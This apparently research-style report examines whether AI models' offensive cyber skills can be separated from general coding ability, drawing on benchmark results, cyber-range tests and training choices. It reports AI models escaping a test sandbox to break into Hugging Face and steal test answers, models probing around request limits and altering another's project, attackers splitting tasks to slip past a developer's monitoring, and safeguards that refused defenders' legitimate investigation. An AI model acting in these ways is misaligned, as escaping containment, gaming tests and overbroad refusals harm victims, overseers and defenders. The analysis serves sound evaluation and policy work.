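The models improved between the studies, but the way people used them changed too. A chatbot only gives advice, so a person has to type the commands, copy back the errors and decide whether to keep going. Claude Code does all of this itself. To separate the two causes, RAND would have needed to give people the newer models as chatbots or run the older models as agents.

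The results have other limits. A statistically insignificant benefit can still be real if the study was too small to detect it. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every solution started from scratch. The targets were also passive. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond, which would cost much more and make the results depend on the defenders' skill.

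Even so, Claude Code is a product for programmers, who use it to run a command, read the error and try something else. That process was enough to solve challenges that people with technical training had failed.

### Are planning and persistence offensive skills?

Planning, persistence and error recovery are shared skills under the operation test. An engineer investigating an outage works toward a goal with an incomplete picture of the system, checking a series of guesses. The Astra models worked in much the same way in Zero Energy. An attacker must also plan for a defender trying to stop the attack, but AISI's ranges didn't test that.

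The result of the demand test is even clearer. Companies want coding agents that can work for hours without supervision, and an agent that gives up at the first error or forgets its task isn't much use to them.

RAND's coding agent needed no expert guidance, which suggests that persistence learned from programming transfers to attacks. But its models may have practiced long attacks during training, in which case some of their persistence would have come from that practice.

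The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models also has two possible explanations. A modest gain in general reliability can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as the arithmetic shows. Or the Astra models may have one specific ability that the older model lacked, such as finding new weaknesses in login systems. Success rates for whole attacks can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could help distinguish them by replacing one difficult step at a time with a ready-made solution and measuring how much further GPT-5.6 Sol gets.

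It makes little sense to call planning, persistence and error recovery offensive skills. A developer that weakened them would damage its model's ability to do long programming jobs about as much as its ability to attack networks. It would make more sense to hold back narrow techniques that most customers would never miss, such as stealing and reusing password hashes. But, as with exploit write-ups, removing them might not stop the strongest models.

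## Evasion, persistence and operational tradecraft

To stay in the freight company's network for months, an intruder needs evasion (avoiding detection), persistence (keeping access) and operational tradecraft (the judgment that keeps a whole operation unnoticed, from choosing the target to hiding who is behind it). Either of the company's two IT staff might notice a failed login, whereas on AISI's Zero Energy range a model could fail for hours and try again because nobody was watching.

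### What the three skills require

Evasion depends on knowing what defenders can see. According to DFRLab, monitoring systems check for signatures of malicious activity, improper attempts to access or change data, and suspicious connections into or out of a network. An intruder has to predict which of these signs an action will produce.

False alarms can make intruders harder to detect. If the freight company's 400 employees log in 4,000 times a day and its monitoring flags 1% of harmless logins, the IT staff would have 40 false alarms to check every day. They would probably make the rule less sensitive, which would also leave some of the intruder's logins unflagged. But the intruder can't see the rule and has to guess how sensitive it is.

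MITRE's *Stealth* defines concealment as blending in with legitimate activity while leaving the defenders' systems intact. Attackers can instead break those systems so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening. This can hide more, but a careful defender may notice that a tool has stopped reporting.

Persistence depends on knowing how computers start, run scheduled jobs, recover from failures and control who can log in. The intruder has to anticipate what the IT staff would do if they found something wrong, since they might restart the portal, reset the administrator's password or restore the file server from a backup. Each of these removes some kinds of access and leaves others, and a recent backup may contain the intruder's changes.

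Tradecraft consists mostly of decisions. An intruder stealing data from a company could also sell its payroll records, but taking them means more activity that someone could notice. The intruder has to decide whether the records are worth that risk, when to work and when to leave. They also have to consider attribution, because investigators who compare two attacks may find a detail that links both to the same person.

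The risk of discovery grows with every action. Suppose each action has an independent 2% chance of alerting the staff. An intruder who needs 40 actions stays unnoticed 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), but one who needs 200 stays unnoticed only 2% of the time. Retrying failed steps greatly improves the odds of success in an unwatched network, but each retry in a watched one is another chance to get caught, so a model that succeeds by trying many things may do much worse there. Real risks aren't independent, since one alert may lead the staff to read the logs more closely, which makes careless retries even more dangerous.

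### Shared knowledge and a different goal

Administrators already have most of the knowledge behind evasion and persistence. To set up a nightly backup, an administrator must know how the system schedules jobs, which account the backup will run under, what it will write to the logs and whether it will start again after a power cut. An intruder needs to know the same things to keep access.

An administrator gives the backup job a clear name and documents it so that colleagues can find it, understand it and see when it fails, while the intruder wants a job that nobody finds. They share the same knowledge under the operation test, but they judge the job by different standards.

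Tradecraft has less in common with engineering. Like an attacker, an engineer who changes a live payment system picks a quiet hour, keeps the change small and decides in advance when to stop. But nobody is trying to identify her and she has no reason to hide, so ordinary engineering involves hardly any judgment about attribution.

A developer therefore can't remove knowledge of logs, scheduled jobs or login systems without making its model a poor assistant for anyone running a server. The developer might instead avoid giving the model practice in using that knowledge to escape detection.

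### Why practice teaches these skills slowly

Programmers learn quickly whether their code works by running it, and exploit writers get feedback nearly as clear. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an exploit either triggers a vulnerability or fails, which makes exploit writing well suited to reinforcement learning.

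An intruder gets no clear signal of whether hiding has worked. If a month passes without a reaction, the intruder may have escaped notice, or the defenders may be watching quietly to learn more. An intruder who suddenly loses access may be unable to tell which of several hundred actions gave them away.

Defenders also differ. One company may ignore remote logins at night because its staff work across time zones, while another investigates every one. A habit that works against the first company can fail immediately against the second, so experience evading detection carries over less reliably than experience with a programming language.

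The written record is also thin. Zhuo and colleagues note that data on complex attacks against real systems is hard to obtain, partly because releasing it raises ethical problems. People whose intrusions succeed have good reason not to describe them. Investigators publish reports, but only about intrusions that were discovered, so a model trained on those reports will learn a lot about methods that defenders already know.

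In *StealthBench*, a test of stealth in AI agents, Dawson and Wood (2026) suggest that training may reward models for finding a vulnerability without penalizing them for leaving traces. They present this as a hypothesis, since their test didn't compare models with different training.

Simulated defenders could remove some of these obstacles, including the shortage of practice. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes automated defenders trained on 2 million simulated steps, with the attacker's strategy, the entry point and the network layout varying between episodes. A developer could instead train an attacker against many different defenders, with immediate feedback on every alert. It is not known whether the resulting skill would work against real security teams.

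### How many people do this work

Official job figures give a rough idea of legitimate demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives the number of US software developers, and its *Information Security Analysts* gives the number of people who protect organizations' networks. O*NET's *Penetration Testers*, part of a US government database of occupations, gives figures for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission.

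| US occupation | Jobs | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 (2025) | 10% from 2025 to 2035 |
| Information security analysts | 192,900 (2025) | 21% from 2025 to 2035 |
| Penetration testers | No separate count; part of a group of 472,000 (2024) | At least 7% for the group from 2024 to 2034 |

Developers outnumber security analysts by about nine to one, and most of an analyst's listed duties are defensive, such as monitoring networks, investigating breaches and maintaining firewalls. Analysts need to know how attackers hide, but few would have to do it themselves.

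The number of penetration testers can only be guessed, because their occupational group also includes many unrelated computer jobs. If there were one for every ten security analysts, the country would have about 19,000, or one for every 90 developers. Even among penetration testers, not all need to hide their activity. Their official profile lists 22 tasks, including tests that simulate known attackers' techniques, but none mentions avoiding detection.

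The NICE framework adds little evidence of how many employers want network-penetration work. NIST dropped that role from the framework for legal reasons, so the change is better evidence of who is allowed to do the work.

British figures are less detailed. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates the country's whole cybersecurity workforce at about 143,000 people, many of whom do no offensive work.

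The claim of low legitimate demand is therefore plausible for jobs that include staying hidden, but more people use the underlying knowledge than job titles indicate.

### Defenders who need offensive skill

Red teams have the clearest need for stealth. If a red team sets off every alarm on its first day, the company learns that its alarms work, but not whether it would notice a patient intruder. To test that, the team has to work patiently and quietly. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that red teams also imitate how real attackers use AI.

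Detection engineers, who write the rules that raise alerts, need a narrower set of abilities. To test a rule, they have to reproduce the behavior it should catch and variations it might miss. This is a large job because the current version of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 more detailed analytics for company networks and cloud systems, according to MITRE. Companies that build security products need to do the same testing, and a blind spot in one product can affect all its customers.

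Neither group needs all of an attacker's skills. A detection engineer can test one behavior at a time in a lab, without choosing a victim, hiding for weeks or disguising who is responsible. Much of the security industry therefore needs people who understand evasion and persistence, while demand for operational tradecraft comes mainly from red teams and governments.

Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders must train AI agents to carry out attacks so they can predict them. For years, they say, a shortage of skilled people protected most organizations, because attackers couldn't afford to tailor an attack to every small target. AI agents remove that limit by trying thousands of targets at little extra cost, and only a few attempts need to succeed. Safeguards on commercial models don't stop attackers who run an open-weight model themselves or build their own.

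Under the proposal's restrictions, developers would test the attacking agents on every stage of an attack, sort them into tiers by ability and confine them to audited cyber ranges. They would then use the results to train and release separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. This supports building specialized attacking models under tight control, but not putting the same skills into a general coding assistant.

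Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that attackers may not trust tools that behave unpredictably, because real attacks often require stealth and discipline. They reply that criminals have adopted unreliable tools before, including early phishing kits, when the tools made attacks cheap enough.

That answer works for the attacker they have in mind, who wants money from many victims and can fail against most of them and still profit. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to worry more about being discovered. So withholding tradecraft from a model would do little against mass crime. It could matter more for espionage, but established intelligence services already have people with the skill.

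### What tests of AI models measure

Most tests leave these skills out. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues criticized the usual evaluations for concentrating on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooking evasion and persistence. Their own tests included challenges in evading software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40% on operational security, and they inferred from this that AI might be moderately effective at helping attackers keep access undetected. That was a cautious inference from a weak model's score, and it is little guide to what current models can do. Almost a year later, Zhuo and colleagues found that widely used benchmarks still didn't cover command and control, the stage at which an intruder communicates with compromised machines.

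Developers' safety policies also focus more on breaking in than on hiding. The Frontier Model Forum lists the cyber abilities that lead its members to consider stronger safeguards, and only Anthropic's entry mentions avoiding detection ("hard-to-detect network intrusions").

Dawson and Wood built their test to fill part of this gap. They gave eight models 14 small simulated targets, each with a careful and a careless route to success. Three AI judges read everything the model had done and decided by majority vote whether it had been stealthy. Failures included leaking a password the model had found, making destructive changes, setting off alarms and taking needless actions.

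| Model | Solved the task | Solved it stealthily | Stealthy share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | 85% |

The models that solved the most tasks weren't the stealthiest. Nemotron and Trinity solved the fewest, but 85% of their successes were clean. Dawson and Wood conclude that ability and stealth are largely independent. But the weaker models may have solved mainly the tasks that were easy to do quietly. On one task, every run by every model was a clean success, while on another the models succeeded in 70% of runs but never stealthily.

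In their written reasoning, the models often identified request limits as a defense but then looked for a way around them. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, referring to saving its remaining requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one task safely, then kept testing by altering somebody else's project. A human professional would have stopped after proving the flaw. These examples come from eight runs that Dawson and Wood chose because the reasoning was detailed, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

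The results are better evidence of how the models tend to behave than of what they can do. The instructions neither required stealth nor discouraged it, and a model told to stay hidden might do better. However, Dawson and Wood report that agents in the real security work on which the test was based made such mistakes even under explicit instructions. The test also made waiting harder, because it cut off each command after 30 seconds while some request limits required a 60-second wait.

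The scoring has weaknesses too. All three judges were models that also took the test. Each pair of judges agreed on 89.9% to 93.9% of runs, but no human experts checked whether they were right. No live defender took part. Several of the failures concern harm to a client more than detection, and a criminal may not care about damaging a customer's data if nobody notices.

Ranges with active defenders are more realistic. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against networks with and without AI defenders that could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond. Without defenders, the attacker captured between 41% and 100% of the available targets, depending on the range. The most effective defense cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero on two networks, of 6 and 30 machines. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker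 went from taking all 16 machines to none. In a simulated company, it progressed a third as fast and took 45% fewer machines.

These results don't measure evasion separately, because the scores count only the targets captured, and a defender that repairs a weakness can stop an attacker without noticing the attacker. The military network also had strong protections before the defender arrived. Most of the researchers are from Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, two security companies, so independent replication would be valuable.

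In the company exercise, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An attacker that is bad at hiding can still win if the defender responds badly, so a model's poor evasion skill offers limited protection to poorly run networks.

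These experiments barely test human defenders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* included five people with experience of reading logs. Three faced one attack strategy and two faced another, using a single monitoring dashboard and a fixed menu of responses. Five people are too few to show how a real security team would compare with an automated one, and a real team could also phone a colleague to ask about a suspicious login.

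### What humans supplied in real intrusions

Attackers were already asking AI for help avoiding detection by March 2025, when Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of attempted misuse. Some wanted to understand how detection software worked, and others wanted to install an add-on silently. Many requests were for ordinary work, such as researching known flaws, writing scripts or finding sensitive documents in a large collection. The requests read as if a person was running the operation and wanted help with parts of it.

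Claude had a much larger role in the state-backed campaign that Anthropic disclosed later in 2025, from reconnaissance to data collection. But it was the human operators who divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, a form of evasion aimed at Anthropic rather than the victims' security staff. AI-assisted attacks are now well documented publicly, and in October 2026 MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK.

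Dawson and Wood describe a case with no human attacker. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment during ExploitGym. The models found and exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They chose the target themselves. The goal was to get the answers, not lasting access, so the incident is weak evidence about the models' ability to stay hidden for months.

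The safeguards on commercial AI models initially blocked Hugging Face's investigators from using those models to analyze the attack, even though the attacking models had operated without such restrictions. A developer that treats every question about an intrusion as a request to commit one can evidently hinder defenders.

It is hard to tell from known incidents how much AI contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident conclusions, because a trend may have causes unrelated to AI. Known incidents also exclude intrusions that nobody detected. This selection bias matters most for evasion, because it could make AI models look worse at hiding than they are.

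## How AI models perform when cyber tasks are left out of their training

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, offers a rough test of whether programming practice alone can teach a model to attack computers, because Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on its abilities and risks, any cybersecurity skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also left such training out of the previous Opus model, Opus 4.8.

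Mythos 5, released in June, was Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work at the time. In its system card, Anthropic describes it as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at exploit development and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 shows how much a model can gain without cyber training. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may show what Opus 5 misses without that training, though that depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

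### What Opus 5 could still learn about hacking

A model can learn a lot about hacking even if its developer never trains it on hacking tasks. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public websites, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It filtered this material but doesn't mention removing writing about security, so the training data probably included vulnerability reports, tutorials and accounts of exploits up to the model's cutoff in May 2026.

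Less obviously, Opus 5 could have picked up useful habits from the text written by other models, even from examples that never mention security, if one of those models was good at exploits. Anthropic doesn't name the models it used, so this is only a possibility.

Ordinary coding tasks also give a model plenty of practice at debugging. Opus 5 probably lacked rewarded practice at the later steps that turn a crash into code execution. Its scores therefore show what happens when a developer omits deliberate practice at attacking, but not what would happen if the developer also removed the knowledge.

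### Three models on four tests

Anthropic ran four tests, including two of its own, on the three models with their safeguards off. One of its own tests is named after OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The model gets an up-to-date program and a starting point for a fuzzer, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It must find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. A crash from a memory error earns 0.2, and the score rises through three stages of control over memory to 1.0 for redirecting the program. The test has about 830 of these starting points, or targets, from 228 projects.

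The other in-house test gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 already found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and the model has to work out which ones it can turn into an exploit. The target is the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, with the browser's sandbox and some other defenses removed, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

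The remaining tests are ExploitBench, which measures exploitation of V8, and nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whole attacks. The last column of the table shows Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets with a top-grade exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
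| Full Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| ExploitBench code execution in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

The Firefox and ExploitBench figures count successful runs, not the number of flaws exploited. On ExploitBench, each model made ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, so Opus 5's 99 successes could have come from as few as ten flaws.

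### Discovery caught up and exploitation lagged

Opus 5 scored on almost as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 and on twice as many as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. We would expect this if finding broken assumptions is a shared skill. A model that gets better at reading and debugging code should also get better at finding flaws, even if its training doesn't reward finding them.

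The 99% figure may overstate how closely the models match. Mythos 5.1, a later model that is clearly better at exploitation, scored on 78.7% of the targets, according to Anthropic's system card. The three models' scores are so close that they may have reached a ceiling, with the remaining fifth of the targets either too hard for all three or impossible to crash. If so, the test can no longer be used to tell good models from excellent ones at finding flaws. In June, Epoch AI had described OSS-Fuzz as perhaps the closest thing to a discovery benchmark on which models still had room to improve.

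In exploitation, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly at the last step, completing the exploit. The Firefox test gives half marks for controlling a register, one of the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. Opus 5 got at least that far in 218 of the 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 225 and Opus 4.8 in 172. Mythos 5 completed the exploit in 98% of the trials where it got that far, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

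Anthropic treats the Firefox results as further evidence that Opus 5 is good at finding vulnerabilities. But the test gives the model the crashes, so the half marks are better evidence that it can handle the early stages of exploitation.

ExploitBench shows a similar pattern. In the condition with prompts to keep trying, Opus 5 demonstrated an average of 10.14 of the 16 abilities per attempt, or 94% of Mythos 5's 10.80. Yet across both conditions, it achieved code execution only 75% as often as Mythos 5. Giving up early can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 remained behind even with these prompts.

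Opus 5 may lack specialized knowledge that the last steps require, or it may be slightly less reliable at every step. A model that is 95% as reliable as another at each of six steps will finish all six about 74% as often, even if it isn't missing any particular skill. Results from ExploitGym don't show which explanation is right. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. The flaws that take longest to exploit may need techniques that Opus 5 doesn't know, or it may use the extra time less well.

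The widest gap in the table, in top-grade OSS-Fuzz exploits, is based on only 17 successes, split 4 to 13. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. Opus 5 also scored one grade below the top on six other targets.

### The rise over Opus 4.8

Without cyber training, Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and about 50 times as many on ExploitBench. It closed 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the Firefox test and 75% on ExploitBench, but only 41% on CyScenarioBench. Its CyScenarioBench score was still 72% of Mythos 5's, mainly because Opus 4.8 had already reached half of Mythos 5's rate.

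SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic attributes the gap in exploitation to its deliberate choice not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That may be the reason, but Anthropic had the same policy for Opus 4.8, which achieved code execution in only two ExploitBench runs. Anthropic says Sonnet 5, another of its 2026 models, also had no targeted cyber training. Sonnet 5 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. Models without deliberate cyber training therefore ranged from 0 to 99 successful runs, so leaving out the tasks evidently doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can do.

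### Were Opus 5 and Mythos 5 equally capable?

A weaker model would struggle with hard exploits whatever its training, so comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is informative only if the two are about equally capable in general. They seem to be. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. Opus 5 scores 160.73 (95% confidence interval about 157 to 167) and Mythos 5 scores 159.46 (about 156 to 165), so the scores don't show that either model is more capable.

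Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to everyday engineering. It gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past moment, and the model must diagnose a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, which scored higher than Mythos 5. Opus 5 was therefore better than Mythos 5 at a demanding kind of debugging, though it was worse at exploitation.

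Models with similar test scores can still differ in ability. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model even though Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests. The same could be true of very long or difficult programming work, which is similar to writing exploits.

Applying the separability ratio here means treating Mythos 5 as the model before a change and Opus 5 as the model after it. The relative loss is 41% on Firefox exploits and 25% on ExploitBench. Because the engineering score didn't fall, the ratio has no finite value and exploitation looks perfectly separable, even though Opus 5 can still take control of V8 in 99 runs. The two also aren't copies of one model trained with and without cyber tasks.

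### How Anthropic trained the Mythos models

A larger uncertainty is how much cyber training Mythos 5 received. The cyber section of the Mythos 5.1 system card covers scores and safeguards but not cyber training. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on exploits, the gap between the models is a reasonable estimate of what that training adds. Otherwise, the gap must come from something else, such as the models' size or their mix of coding tasks, and can't be used to estimate the effect of withholding cyber training.

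A model's exploitation results can evidently improve a lot while its general score hardly changes. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the general index rose by only 2.5 points, well within its margin of error. But ExploitBench runs with code execution rose from 132 to 222, full Firefox exploits from 221 to 245, and top-grade OSS-Fuzz exploits from 13 to 17.

Targeted training would explain that, but so might practice at other tasks with fast, clear feedback, even if none involved security. Exploit writing is also a task with this kind of feedback, and METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, found that the model, like other leading models, was especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plentiful feedback.

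### Results on AISI's ranges

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reproduces the findings in its system card. Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, the small company network.

No model had finished Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols and signed network traffic. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It also failed to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, though it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

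Opus 5 did well without deliberate training on cyber tasks, which fits the view that getting through a network depends mostly on skills shared with software engineering.

CyScenarioBench also measures whole attacks, but Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are, whereas AISI's ranges recorded detections that nobody acted on. Opus 5 may therefore have been worse than Mythos 5 at coping with defenders, which is a more offense-specific skill than finding a route through a network.

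The solve rate alone can't confirm this. A model can also fail CyScenarioBench by forgetting its plan, choosing the wrong branch or getting stuck on a broken command. With ten attempts per range, AISI could also easily have missed a moderate difference between the models.

### Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, two months after Opus 5. According to its *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

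In a Japanese comparison of the models, *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開*, 三村 (2026) reports new CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so Anthropic probably changed the challenges or settings. Mythos 5's score also rose from 36.7% in June to 47.0% in July, so only scores from the same announcement are safe to compare.

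It is unclear whether Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5, so it is also unclear what the model's results show about whether hacking skills can be separated from software engineering skills. In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic begins the passage on cyber evaluations by saying that it did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. The matching passage for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. Anthropic may have changed its policy or simply not repeated the point there.

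If Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, general progress alone closed the gap in exploitation within three months. Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 in July, and by late September Opus 5.5 had drawn level with a much better Mythos model. General progress was substantial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places Opus 5.5 level on most work with Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards for public use. If Anthropic did train Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, its scores show only that a developer can add the skill quickly, and Opus 5 remains the better test of leaving those tasks out.

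Anthropic's less expensive models also improved. Sonnet 5.5, released later in September, was the first Sonnet model with the cyber safeguards that Anthropic had reserved for its best models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*), which suggests that Anthropic considered it considerably more dangerous than Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5, a budget model for quick, repetitive jobs, followed in October. It is also better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

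### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

Anthropic's tests cover its own models over a few months. To compare models from several developers over a longer period, Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI, a version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that combines the results of many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind it:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch AI first estimates D and α for each benchmark from the results of many models. It then holds them fixed and finds the value of C that brings a model's predicted scores closest to its actual ones. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

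Suppose that α is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 155 and 165 (these numbers are invented). On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 140, the formula predicts scores of 82% and 92%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160, it predicts 38% and 62%. The same difference in capability produces a much larger gap in scores on the harder benchmark.

This helps explain an early dispute about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Many of the tests relied on by people who thought it was no better were nearly too easy for both models. Some results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's partners in April. The gap between the models was larger on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were harder.

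Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the jump was probably real but its size is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Mythos Preview's lead reflects skill at attacking more than at discovery or defense. Much of the lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts, and only one of the benchmarks focuses on defense.

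A lead on a cyber index also doesn't show that the model's improvement was specific to security. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic interprets Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the whole trend in its general index. A general improvement would raise cyber scores too. Comparing a model's Cyber-ECI with its general ECI would be a better way to tell whether it is especially good at security. A higher Cyber-ECI would mean that the model does better on cyber benchmarks than its other results predict.

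The index can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than other abilities, because Epoch AI scales every specialized index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If models had improved twice as much at hacking as at mathematics between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both indices would still rise by 20 points, since Epoch AI fixes those two models at 130 and 150. The indices can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models moving from below-average to above-average results in a field.

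### Is cyber skill a by-product of general progress?

The Decoder reports that AISI sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress. This is a hypothesis about the cause, since AISI's tests measure only what models can do.

If the hypothesis is right, AI models will keep getting better at hacking for as long as developers keep improving the models' coding ability, even if the developers never train them on cyber tasks. Offensive ability should then grow about as fast as general ability.

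In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' cyber ability was doubling every eight months. It later cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It is unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

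The best evidence for the by-product hypothesis is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, since Anthropic says it withheld cyber training from both. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly the same general score and differed greatly at completing exploits. Mythos 5.1 then improved greatly at exploitation with little change in its general score. Neither result fits the idea that attack skill is purely a by-product of general ability, unless the general score misses some broad ability that exploit writing depends on.

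The evidence better fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which general progress raises every model's offensive ability and something else, possibly cyber training, gave the Mythos models an additional advantage in exploitation. If so, leaving cyber tasks out of training would delay a model's offensive skills but not prevent them. For attacks on small, weakly defended networks, the delay was a few months. In July, AISI found Opus 5 about as capable of such attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

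## Removing offensive skills during training

Leaving cyber tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, gives a model less practice, but the model can still learn in other ways how to attack computers. A developer that wants a larger effect has to make the model worse at attacks on purpose. It can filter text about attacks out of the pretraining data, train the model against the skill, or use unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge.

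### Filtering the pretraining text

To filter pretraining data, a developer scores every document using keyword lists or a small model trained to recognize the unwanted subject, then deletes the documents that score too high and pretrains on the rest. But the developer has to choose what to delete before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. If the filter misses something important, the only complete remedy is to repeat pretraining from the start.

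Filters also delete harmless documents. Suppose, hypothetically, that a collection of a billion documents includes a million that explain how to attack computers. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly deletes 1% of the rest would remove 950,000 documents about attacks and about 10 million harmless ones, and it would miss 50,000 about attacks. Low-level programming would probably lose the most harmless documents, because a filter for exploits is most likely to wrongly delete text that resembles them, such as guides to debugging memory errors.

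Some documents, such as published security fixes, show programmers how to correct a mistake but also reveal to attackers where it was. Opus 4.6 found a flaw in GhostScript by reading an old fix and looking for places that lacked it. A filter that deletes exploit tutorials but keeps fixes therefore leaves in a lot of material a model could use to learn hacking. Deleting the fixes too would remove the examples that help a coding model learn to write safe code.

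The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and removed text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Cybersecurity would be a harder case, because a model has to know how software fails to write excellent software.

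### Training against the skill

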